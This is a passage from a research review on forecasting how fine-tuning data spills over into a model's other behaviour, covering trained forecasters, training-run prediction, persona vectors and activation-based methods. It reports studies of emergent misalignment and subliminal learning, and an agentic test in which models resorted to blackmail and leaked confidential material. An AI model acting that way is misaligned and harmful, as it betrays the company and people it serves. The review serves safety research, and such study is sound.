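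### What a forecaster learns from quiz labels

There is still good reason to doubt that quiz results carry over to other behavior. The decomposed forecaster learned its weights from quiz outcomes, so it can only learn which datasets change quiz answers. If some data makes a model manipulative in long conversations but doesn't change its multiple-choice answers, the label is "no", and the forecaster learns to rate similar data as safe.

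The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with a large gap of this kind. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models control of email and access to sensitive information at a fictional company, then gave them conflicting goals. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material, although they score well on ordinary safety tests.

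Even among simple questions, the format can change the result. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) had fine-tuned models assess their own harmfulness in several formats. In their self-assessments, models trained on trivia appeared strongly harmful when they had to make a decision and least harmful when they had to give a number. A forecaster that is accurate on the format it was trained on could therefore still be wrong about the other.

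Chen and colleagues also note that their forecaster judges a whole dataset, but their filter has to decide about single examples. A forecast that a dataset will cause deception could be correct without identifying the 244 conversations responsible. They propose estimating the contribution of individual examples, and taking labels from behavioural audits or simulated deployment instead of the quiz. Audit labels would be closer to what developers care about, but would take many conversations to produce. The Petri comparison used 1,500 for each version of one model and still couldn't resolve the differences.

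### Acting on a forecast hides the outcome

Acting on forecasts makes it harder to tell how good they were. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten datasets a 60% chance of making a model more deceptive, and six of them would. If the developer trains on all ten as they are, the Brier score is 0.24 and the calibration is perfect. If the developer filters the datasets first, perhaps only two make the model more deceptive. The Brier score then rises to 0.32 and the forecasts look badly overconfident, even though they were right about the unfiltered data.

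Medicine has the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors who see a high forecast give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. A model can also score well after deployment without being helpful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because its use hasn't changed the outcomes.

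If the developer discards the flagged datasets, there is no outcome to score those forecasts against. The record will then contain only datasets with low forecasts, so it will show the dangers the forecaster missed but none of its false alarms. The developer could keep discarding good data because of an overcautious forecaster and never find out.

A partial solution is to forecast separately for each possible action, for example "60% if we train on the data as it is, 20% if we filter it first". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that such forecasts stay well defined when a forecast affects the outcome only by influencing the action. That condition seems to hold here, because the forecast can affect the trained model only through the choice of data or recipe.

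The developer still sees only the outcome of the action taken. If every dataset with a high forecast is filtered, nobody tests the 60% forecast. Testing it requires training on at least a random sample of the flagged datasets without filtering them, as Chen and colleagues did for every case in the benchmark. This is fairly safe and takes fairly little compute in research on small models that nobody will deploy. For a developer's strongest model, it would mean deliberately creating the misaligned model that the forecast was supposed to prevent.

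## Language models trained to predict the results of training

When Chen and colleagues asked models to forecast how fine-tuning would change them, the forecasts were no better than chance. Tianyi Qiu instead trained a model to make such forecasts, in an Anthropic Fellows Program project mentored by Alex Cloud and Fabien Roger. The method worked on fairly predictable spillover, but Qiu did not test it on surprising spillover. Other researchers have had more success with an apparently similar problem, predicting whether a training change will achieve its intended result.

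### Why examples in the prompt don't reproduce fine-tuning

A language model can often pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and researchers often treat it as an approximation of fine-tuning that takes little compute. An easy way to forecast spillover might therefore be to put some of the training examples in the prompt and see how the model answers a question on another subject.

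The approximation is poor for the questions that matter here. Emergent misalignment appears when a model is fine-tuned on flawed examples, but not when the same examples are only in its prompt. In Qiu's illustration, a model is asked how much to invest. It declines to give unethical advice when flawed examples from a career-advice dataset are in its prompt, but recommends putting everything into the stock market after being fine-tuned on them.

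This is probably because a model with examples in its prompt still has its original parameters, so it can treat the examples as being about careers and answer a question about money as it normally would. Fine-tuning changes parameters the model uses for every question.

### How the forecaster gets its training targets

Qiu's method trains the model to make up the difference. For each pair of domains, such as career advice and finance advice, it has four steps:

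1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the career dataset.
2. Ask this copy some finance questions and record its answers.
3. Give the original model random career examples in its prompt, followed by one of the same finance questions.
4. Adjust the original model's parameters to make the recorded answer more probable.

After enough pairs, the model should answer as its fine-tuned copy would, even for a dataset on which nobody has fine-tuned a copy.

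Qiu had two main reasons to expect this to work. Much of fine-tuning's effect on behaviour might be to switch the model between a few broad characters, which would be easy to learn. The model might also already have some knowledge of itself, which training would only need to bring out.

A good score wouldn't show self-knowledge, because the forecaster could succeed by learning how models in general respond to training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and on one test their predictions improved. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of each model's behaviour, because the fine-tuning had made each model more typical. One could test for self-knowledge in Qiu's set-up by training a different model on the same targets and seeing whether it does worse.

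*Strangers to Themselves* also found that training a model to predict its own behaviour changes that behaviour. The predictions of one fine-tuned Llama model partly described how it had behaved before the fine-tuning. This is less of a problem for Qiu's purpose, because a developer would fine-tune the original model and not the forecaster.

### The test with 100 kinds of advice

The first experiments used 100 domains of slightly harmful advice, including careers, education and finance. Qiu used 50 of them to train the forecaster and held out the other 50. Pairing each of the first 50 datasets with questions from each of the same 50 domains gives 2,500 training pairs. The remaining 7,500 pairs form three equal test groups: new datasets with familiar question domains, familiar datasets with new question domains, and pairs in which both are new.

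One fine-tuned model can answer questions from every domain, so 50 fine-tuning runs are enough for all 2,500 training pairs. But because many pairs share a fine-tuned model, they are far from independent. The held-out domains are also advice, so even the hardest group only tests new subjects within a familiar kind of dataset.

To score a forecast, the researchers had a language model rate how evil the answers were, from 0 to 100. They then calculated the RMSE between the ratings of the forecaster's answers and those of the fine-tuned model's real answers, across pairs. A forecaster could therefore do well by predicting how evil the real answers would be, even if its wording was quite different.

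The forecaster was compared with three baselines. The first was the untrained model with the same examples in its prompt. The other two used real answers from fine-tuned models, shuffled either across training datasets within the same question domain, which ignored the training data, or across question domains within the same training dataset, which ignored the domain.

The forecaster built from Qwen-3-4B-Base beat all three references in every test group. The smaller one, built from Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Base, lost to both shuffled references, largely because its answers had the wrong overall distribution of scores. Correlation doesn't measure that kind of error. On correlation, the smaller forecaster beat the reference that ignored the question domain but lost to the one that ignored the training data, which had a nearly perfect score.

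### What the near-perfect reference exposes

This is the base-rate problem again, with question domains in place of failure modes. Suppose models fine-tuned on career, law or fitness advice all score about 12 on finance questions and about 5 on education questions. A forecaster who memorises those two numbers will be almost exactly right for every dataset. The forecasts will also correlate strongly with the outcomes, because the models score higher on finance than on education.

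Even a perfect forecaster therefore couldn't have shown much skill at predicting spillover in the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment. Qiu interprets the comparison to mean that training made no difference to this model. I think it supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that the choice of dataset made little difference. The reference's answers come from fine-tuned models, so it would be just as accurate if all the datasets had made the model worse by the same amount.

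The result for the larger model is more informative because its forecaster did beat this reference. The choice of dataset mattered, and the forecaster predicted some of its effect. It is less clear whether size explains the contrast between the two models, since they also come from different generations of Qwen.

### The surprising cases that did not appear

No people took the test, so beating these references doesn't show that the forecaster could beat a person. Anyone who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can guess that training a model on bad advice about one subject will lead it to give bad advice on others.

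Qiu therefore tried domains with no obvious connection, such as how the model apologises and how many books it reads a year. Fine-tuning on one domain still changed the model's answers in some of the others, though in fairly sensible ways. For example, a model trained to say that its dream job was to be an artist might also say that it handled stress through creative activities. A forecaster based on Qwen3-14B did well on these domains, as measured by both RMSE and correlation.

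In a stranger example, researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to name places related to arbitrary numbers, using the old German names of cities that are now Polish, such as Danzig. They then asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is overly aggressive. The fine-tuned model answered "Poland" and "German". Without fine-tuning, but with the examples in its prompt, the model answered "Ukraine" and "Russia". A forecaster trained on quite different domains answered "Belgium" and "Montenegro", which were both wrong. This is only one case, and a person who noticed the German names might have guessed the fine-tuned model's answers.

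The team tried hard to find spillover that people could not predict, using nine published cases of strange generalization and new datasets built around historical figures, broad personas and character traits. One set consisted of harmless facts about a person, as in the Hitler experiment. None of these produced surprising behaviour in models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest the team used in the time available.

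None of the models tried produced surprising outcomes on those datasets. Qiu suspects that the models were too small, as the published cases used much larger ones. The method therefore remains untested on the surprising outcomes it was meant to predict.

### Predicting which research idea will work

This shortage of outcomes doesn't affect researchers who forecast intended results, because papers and training logs routinely report those results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two competing research ideas and asked which had done better on most of a set of benchmarks. For example, both ideas might be ways to get a model to answer forbidden requests. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, using 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 later pairs for testing.

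GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time before training on these pairs and 77% after training on the outcomes alone. When the researchers also trained it on its own written reasoning, accuracy was about 48%. Chen and colleagues later found a similar result with Inkling.

A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea with the pair in both orders. Random guessing in each order would score 25%, which is lower than the starting figure of about 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore be greater consistency rather than better judgement.

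The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing for a harder set of 45 pairs. A majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. The difference is seven pairs, so it's weak evidence of how much better the system is. The system's accuracy was 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas, which it couldn't have read about.

### Predicting experiments in 2026

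Newer models have some of this skill without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing programs that tackle eight machine-learning competition tasks. Five frontier models predicted the new score from the task, the current program and its score, and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with the right direction 82% of the time and an R² (here, the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes) of 0.49. Accuracy varied a lot between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's R² ranging from 0.02 to 0.81.

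Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates how much ideas change the score. When the real change was 2 standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should predict smaller changes than the largest ones that occur, just as a good weather forecaster rarely predicts record rainfall. If the forecasts were unbiased, the slope of predicted changes against actual ones would equal R². For Opus 5.5, the slope was 0.61 and R² was 0.49. This means that when it predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8 (0.49/0.61), so by this measure its predictions were somewhat too large.

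Records of earlier experiments considerably improve a model's predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of new changes with and without the results of past experiments. Across five research settings, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains was 0.506 without these records and 0.774 with them. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.628 to 0.729 across five pretraining set-ups.

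In one of those set-ups, adding records helped much more than extra reasoning. Raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, whereas adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892. Chen and colleagues' prompted forecasters also improved most when they were given results from other models, so this finding may apply to spillover.

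### Forecasting a run from its beginning

A forecaster can also predict the rest of a training run from its start. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests this on 682 real runs, giving the forecaster the first 20% of each run along with its settings, description and code. The skill score measures improvement over a baseline that repeats the last value seen. On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, only slightly above the 0.62 scored by the best method that simply extends the curve.

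Predicting loss may not require a language model. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used TabPFN, a general model for tables of numbers, which needed no further training for the task. On one collection of runs, its average error in predicting the final loss was 0.0080, compared with 0.0109 for a language model fine-tuned to predict it. The language model did better on the larger models in another collection.

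On 25 August 2026, Li and Liu also froze a prediction of the rest of the loss curve for a public run of a 535-billion-parameter model, which was then 3.84% complete. Over the next 14 checkpoints, their average error was 0.0216, compared with 0.0576 for the project's own forecast. Their advantage depended on having the run's first few measurements, without which their error would have been 0.0788. The result is closer to one successful forecast than to 14, because the checkpoints all come from the same run and reach only 14.61% of the way through it.

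### Whether the skill holds for reinforcement learning

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Reward curves are much noisier than loss curves, and in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Claude Opus 5 had the highest skill at predicting them, at 0.43. That is well below its skill on losses but far above the 0.13 of the best curve-extending method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on fine-tuning losses, with a skill of 0.65, but its skill on rewards was −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value.

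Forecasters trained on past runs had the same difficulty. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on public runs predicted losses as well as the best language models, but its skill at predicting rewards was negative. Training it on more public runs lowered that skill further, from −0.08 to −0.64 when it saw only the curve and settings. A later version reached 0.22 on the reinforcement learning runs in a separate development set, so the problem may be fixable.

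Wang and colleagues tested a different skill, predicting how changes to the set-up would affect a model's coding score after reinforcement learning. Using records of 34 earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.48 to 0.62 on 115 new experiments. The average error was still 4.17 percentage points.

Language models can predict the results of reinforcement learning to a useful degree, particularly if the developer only needs a ranking. They are less useful for warning that a run is about to fail. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the best forecasters separated failing runs from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.73, even when the failure was only 2% of the run's budget away.

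### TuneAhead

The most accurate forecasts of fine-tuning results come from decision trees, not a language model. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with different datasets and settings. For each run, it recorded 14 properties of the dataset, such as its size and how many near-duplicates it contained, and 10 measurements from a short training run of 100 steps, such as how steadily the loss fell. The decision trees learned to use these to predict the model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

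On 370 held-out runs, the RMSE was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points. The error was 3.50 using only the dataset properties and 3.38 using only the short trial run. Only predictions from the dataset properties alone are strictly forecasts, because the trial run involves some training, although its 100 steps are a small part of a full run.

Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, explain what a trial run can and can't do by splitting the expected squared error of the best possible forecast in two:

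> Error after c steps = error that would remain after watching the whole run + extra error from having seen only c steps

A longer trial reduces only the second part, with diminishing returns. TuneAhead's results fit this pattern, since doubling the trial to 200 steps raised the share of predictions within 2 points only from 82.5% to 82.8%.

The 1.47 figure applies to one model. The error was 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B, even though the researchers trained a separate predictor for each. They attribute the larger errors to having fewer runs to learn from (400 and 450, respectively).

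The scores in the main experiment also varied widely. The reported R² values imply that always predicting the average score would have given an error of about 17 points. One run scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. TuneAhead's success therefore comes partly from recognising runs that go badly wrong, which is useful for saving computing time but probably easier than predicting subtle changes.

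### Why this skill need not carry over to spillover

The insecure-code experiments show how a forecaster could predict a target score well but miss training's effects on other behavior. Most of TuneAhead's dataset measurements, such as length and repetition, would probably be similar for the original dataset and the educational version. A forecaster might correctly predict that both teach the model to write insecure code, but miss that only the original makes it broadly misaligned.

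Training acts directly on the loss or the reward, which strongly limits how they can move, but it affects answers to unrelated questions only indirectly. Two runs could have almost the same loss curve and produce models that behave quite differently outside the training task. The start of the curve also gives the forecaster earlier measurements of the quantity to be predicted. Getting such measurements for spillover would require pausing the run to test the model's behaviour, which seems worth trying.

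The changes are often smaller too. An error of 1.47 points is excellent when scores vary by 17 points, but some positive labels in Chen and colleagues' benchmark came from rises of less than one point, which a 1.47-point error could easily hide.

Forecasts can also become less accurate once developers act on them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose experiments that a forecaster rated highly. When the forecaster's records of past experiments stayed fixed, its accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than guessing, because the training had favoured proposals that the forecaster overrated. Running some of the favoured experiments and adding their results to the records kept accuracy at 61% or above. *MLE-World* (2026), which predicts the output of machine-learning programs without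 running them, also includes a rule for when to run them instead. A developer who keeps editing a dataset until a spillover forecaster rates it safe could have the same problem. To find out, they would need to fine-tune on some of the approved datasets.

There is some evidence, though, that measurements chosen to predict one result can also predict another. Luo and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models again on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They trained a new predictor for this score using the same 24 measurements, and its error was only 2.17 points. However, a run that ruins a model will lower both its MMLU and TruthfulQA scores. A harder test would keep only the runs with healthy MMLU scores and test whether the predictor could identify which of those models had become less truthful. Luo and colleagues themselves say that TuneAhead shouldn't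 be used as a safety filter.

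## Predicting spillover from a model's activations

TuneAhead's best forecasts needed a short trial run of training. Several groups have tried to avoid training by measuring the model's activations on a dataset instead. This might also fix a weakness of the decomposed forecaster, which could barely distinguish between models. The activations do contain real information, but forecasts based on them of how much a behaviour will change have been unreliable.

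### Why activations might reveal what training will do

When a language model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, typically several thousand, for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states in some papers. They vary with the input, whereas the model's parameters change only during training. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which most of the methods below measure.

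A short calculation shows why activations might help. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix W, and a training example produces the input activations x. One step of training changes W by −η e xᵀ, where η is the learning rate and e is an error signal describing how the layer's output should have differed. If a different prompt produces the input activations z, the layer's output for that prompt changes by

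> −η e (x · z)

The dot product x · z is large when the two inputs produce similar activations and zero when the activations have nothing in common. If the model represents medical questions and do-it-yourself questions in similar ways, training on one should therefore affect the other. Anyone with access to the model can measure that similarity before training.

The calculation covers only one step in one layer, and activations change over a whole training run. Spillover also depends on the error signal, e. If the model already gives the answer in the training data, e is close to zero, so the step has little effect on other prompts, however similar they are.

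Zhang and colleagues found some support for this picture in experiments on emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning two Qwen models, they measured how much the activations for each test question overlapped with those for the training questions. Fine-tuning tended to shift a test question's activations in the same way as the training questions' when the overlap was greater. In the middle layer, a curve fitted to this relationship accounted for 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when they measured overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for 26%. But these figures measure changes inside the model, and similar internal changes needn't produce similar behaviour.

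### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who built AlignmentForecastBench.) A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

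1. Write one prompt that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each prompt, and discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
3. Average the activations at one layer over the text of the remaining answers, separately for the two prompts.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model generates text strengthens the trait. This is called steering, and it is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

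To predict the effect of a dataset, the 2025 team compared the training answers with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts:

> Projection difference = (average activation on training answers − average activation on the model's own answers) · v

Here v is the persona vector, scaled to a length of 1. In an invented example with only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the activations average (5, 10) over the training answers and (4, 8) over the model's own answers. The difference is (1, 2), and its projection onto v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A positive number means the training answers show more of the trait than the model's own answers do, so training on them should strengthen the trait.

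The subtraction does roughly what the error signal did in the earlier calculation, because it removes whatever the model would have written anyway. Since 2.2 isn't a rate or a probability, someone would have to compare projections with outcomes in earlier training runs to learn what that value usually leads to.

The method also assumes that a direction found before training still means the same thing afterwards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found some evidence for this by extracting vectors for four traits at different points in the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training, and vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The directions did change considerably, with a similarity of only about 0.3 between the earliest vectors and those at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning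 on a thousand examples changes a model much less than most of pretraining does, so it seems reasonable to expect the vectors to still work afterwards.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that someone has to choose the traits in advance. Researchers can use a persona vector for sycophancy to predict sycophancy, but they would not have prepared a vector for every odd preference a model might learn from a dataset.

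### Data2Behavior: adding a dataset to the model's activations

*From Data to Behavior* proposes a forecasting method, Manipulating Data Features, that needs no list of traits. It summarises the whole dataset as a set of average activations, adds them to the model's activations while the model answers test questions, and measures the resulting behaviour. The paper calls the forecasting task Data2Behavior.

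The researchers tested it on datasets designed to teach a preference without mentioning it. To make the panda dataset, they told a model that it loved pandas, had it produce harmless material such as continuations of number sequences, and removed anything that seemed related to pandas. A model fine-tuned on such data can still pick up the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. Similar datasets used ordinary instructions and answers to promote Ronald Reagan, the UK and New York City.

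The method first runs every training example through the unmodified model and records the activations at the final word fragment. At each layer l, it averages these over the n examples:

> h(l) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ(l)

Then the model answers a test question, such as "What is your favorite animal?", with this average added to its own activations a(l) at every layer:

> New activations = a(l) + α h(l)

The scale factor α controls how strongly the dataset influences the answer. The forecast is the share of answers that mention pandas. No parameters change at any stage.

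The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of answers that mention the target, and the errors are in percentage points.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training | Forecast's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | 4.2 | 16.6 |
| UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
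| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | 76.4 | 89.0 |
| New York | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| Average | | | | 40.5 | 46.0 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are impressive, since the data contains no visible sign of either. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but misses most of a very large change. The New York forecast gets the direction wrong. On average, the method is only slightly better than predicting no change, and with four cases that advantage could easily be luck.

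The paper compares the method with weaker baselines. One searches the data for keywords, and another asks GPT-4o to look for signs of the hidden preference. Both score 0% throughout, even though GPT-4o's prompt explained subliminal learning. For the Reagan data, however, GPT-4o was told to rate how much pro-Reagan sentiment an answer contains, not to predict the model's rate after training. A person who found no sign of Reagan would sensibly forecast the existing rate of 9.4%, not 0%.

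The results also raise doubts about whether the method can predict which models will show more spillover. Its panda forecast was slightly lower for Qwen2.5-32B than for the smaller Qwen3-14B, but after training, Qwen2.5-32B mentioned pandas about twice as often.

### What went wrong with New York

The method failed on the New York dataset even though the untrained model's activations contained a trace of the preference. The researchers took 200 examples from that dataset and 200 from an ordinary one, and estimated how strongly the activations pointed towards the words "New York City". The two datasets looked alike near the start of each example, but later on the New York activations pointed more strongly towards the city.

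However, training on the ordinary dataset also lowered the rate, from 75.8% to 0.8%. Fine-tuning on this kind of data evidently made Qwen3-14B almost stop naming New York, whether or not the data contained the hidden preference. The New York data left the rate 2.6 points higher than the ordinary data did, which is the direction the method predicted, so a matched comparison like Kaplan's would count this case as a small success on direction. But the method would have misled a developer who wanted to know how often the trained model would name New York, because it forecast 83% and the actual rate was 3.4%.

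The published table also makes it hard to judge the forecasts for ordinary data. When a forecast differed from the original rate by less than a threshold, the researchers recorded it as 0%. The 0% forecast for New York after ordinary training therefore probably means that the method predicted little change and missed a drop of 75 points, even though it looks close to the real rate of 0.8%. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers instead replaced small changes with the original rate. Doing the same for the forecasts would have avoided the confusion.

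### The safety datasets

The researchers also predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe responses to 200 attack prompts, which are written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. Before training, it gave unsafe responses 40.75% of the time.

| Training data | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some on safety | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Harmless instructions, none on safety | 52.10 | 44.85 |
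| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

The average error is 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. The method correctly forecast a rise for all four datasets. It also put each pair in the right order, including the surprising result that secure code did slightly more damage than insecure code. (These are attack prompts, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that secure code caused no broad misalignment in ordinary conversation.)

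The method rated both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets, when the reverse was true. A developer who used these ratings to choose two of the four datasets to inspect would have picked the two less risky ones. The rank correlation across the four is −0.6, which means little with so few cases but gives no reason for confidence in the method.

### How the researchers chose the scale factor

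The predictions depend on α, and the paper gives two accounts of how the researchers chose it. According to the main text, they tried values from 0 to 8 and selected "the best result" as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the outcome, the predictions aren't forecasts, because the researchers used the outcome to choose them. According to the appendix, they used the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently, which doesn't require knowing the outcome.

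The published figures fit the rule in the appendix better. For the instruction data with some safety content, α = 1 would have given 43.25%, 1.4 points from the outcome, but the researchers reported the α = 2 result, which was off by 5.4 points. For the instruction data without safety content, α = 1 would also have been much closer. The Reagan result fits both rules, because the largest workable value also came closest to 98.4%. The researchers could have avoided this ambiguity by preregistering one rule.

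Even the appendix's rule is an odd way to forecast the size of a change. It measures how far someone can push a model before its writing breaks down, which needn't match how far training will push it. The forecast would be the same whatever the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. It hardly depends on the amount of data either. With α = 1, averaging 4 Reagan examples gave a forecast of 15.6%, and averaging 256 gave 16.6%. The researchers present this as a sign of efficiency, and it does save computing time, but nobody would expect fine-tuning on 4 examples to have the same effect as fine-tuning on the full 8,747.

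Another result casts doubt on what the added activations represent. If a dataset's average activation points towards unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should make the model safer. But for the instructions with some safety content, the unsafe rate rose from 40.75% to 47.25% when the average was added (α = 2) and to 48% when it was subtracted (α = −2). At least part of the predicted rise may therefore have come from disturbing the model and not from the content of the data. Disturbance alone doesn't fully explain the result, because adding a random vector lowered the rate to 35.68%.

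The method might work better if it first subtracted an average for ordinary data, the way a persona vector subtracts one set of answers from another. The plain average includes everything the examples have in common, such as their format and language, most of which has nothing to do with pandas. The hidden-preference datasets also contained only biased examples. The researchers expect the task to be harder when biased examples are mixed with normal ones, which is more likely in practice.

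### Predicting how training on one value affects others

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether activations could predict a much larger set of outcomes. They tried to predict how training a model on one "value", such as admitting uncertainty, avoiding a preachy tone or respecting a user's choices, would change its behaviour on the other values.

The researchers began with 211 principles in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and reduced them to 66 distinct values that a single conversation could test. For 49 of these, public preference data could supply 4,000 training pairs per value. They trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time, using preference training in some runs and supervised fine-tuning in others. Each of the eight combinations of model and method produced a table with 49 rows for the trained values and 66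 columns for the measured values.

To measure each value, the researchers gave the model scenarios in which two values conflict, about 340 per value and 11,188 in total. In one, a gardener who has read contradictory advice demands a definite yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. A language model judged how well each response followed the value being measured.

Let a be the model's average score on a value before training and a′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The transfer score is

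> G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same
>
> G = (a′ − a) / a if the score fell

A positive G is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved, and a negative G is the share of the original score that was lost, with a minus sign. If training on honesty about creative work raises the score for admitting uncertainty from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If it lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. The two values of G have the same magnitude, even though the score falls by more points than it rises.

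Dividing by a different number for falls keeps G between −1 and 1. An earlier version of the formula always divided by 1 − a, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.65 would have scored −6. Liu and colleagues checked several versions of the formula on one model, and the rankings of the results were almost identical.

Spillover was substantial. After preference training, Qwen-3-8B's average G was 0.33 on the trained value, and the average absolute change on other values was 0.18. Noise inflates the second figure somewhat, because random changes in either direction count as positive.

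### Activations against descriptions

The researchers then represented each value in several ways and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of values, which measures how closely their directions agree. The prediction is that training on one value will help a similar value more than a dissimilar one.

Representing each value by its written description gave a rank correlation of only 0.05 between the similarities and the measured transfer. Using example responses that followed or violated each value worked better, even when an ordinary text-comparison model processed them. The best methods based on activations, which included persona vectors, reached 0.45.

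If the figures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means that the method correctly picks the larger of two random cases of transfer about 65% of the time. Predictions based on descriptions would be right about 52% of the time. Two values can therefore sound alike yet be almost unrelated in training, so anyone forecasting from a list of principles should be cautious.

The design avoids the problem with the scale factor in *From Data to Behavior* because the researchers chose the layer for their persona vectors without using the transfer results. For the smaller models, they tested how well each layer steered the model on separate questions, and they kept the same relative depth for the larger ones. They also built the vectors from generic examples of each value, not the training data. This makes the result more general, but the method therefore gives the same forecast for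 every dataset that teaches a given value, good or bad.

The correlation also pools all the measured values. Some values may shift easily whatever the training data, so part of the 0.45 could come from recognising those values, just as base rates helped forecasters on AlignmentForecastBench. Calculating the correlation separately for each value would show how much.

The strongest alternative to activations is the record of other training runs. When two models received the same kind of training, their tables of transfer had a rank correlation between 0.87 and 0.94. Across the two kinds of training, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.69. A developer who had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on all 49 values could therefore use the results to rank the effects on a much larger model far better than by using persona vectors. The tables share test scenarios, and those for the same kind of training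 also share datasets, so the agreement might be lower in less controlled conditions. Activations would be most useful for values that nobody has trained a model on.

The researchers also tested whether persona vectors could predict if a model would keep to its values after a reply that violated them was inserted into the conversation. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 combinations of six values. Models kept to their values more often when the six values had similar persona vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear relationship with the result. The correlation would probably be lower for randomly chosen combinations, because the researchers deliberately picked ones that covered a wide range of similarity.

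### One-way transfer, and why a ranking isn't a probability

Similarity between two traits is symmetric, but transfer between them can work mainly in one direction. Suppose training on honesty changes tact by G = 0.5, while training on tact changes honesty by only 0.1. A similarity score makes the same prediction for both, so at best it can predict a value in between.

To find out how much this matters, Liu and colleagues compared the measured tables with symmetric versions of the same tables. The correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the ceiling for any method that uses symmetric similarities. Symmetry therefore explains only a small part of the shortfall, and most of the gap between 0.45 and 0.89 must have other causes. A method could in principle exceed the ceiling by representing each value twice, once for how it affects other values and once for how it responds to them.

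A developer also can't learn from a ranking whether training would help or harm, because transfer scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same order as scores of −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. A cosine similarity of 0.4 isn't a 40% probability, either. To get a probability, somebody would have to collect earlier cases with similarities of about 0.4 and count how often the change passed a chosen threshold.

### Predicting changes in exam scores

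A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Ideally each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as a mathematical definition. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these features to predict how fine-tuning on mathematics would affect a model's scores in other subjects.

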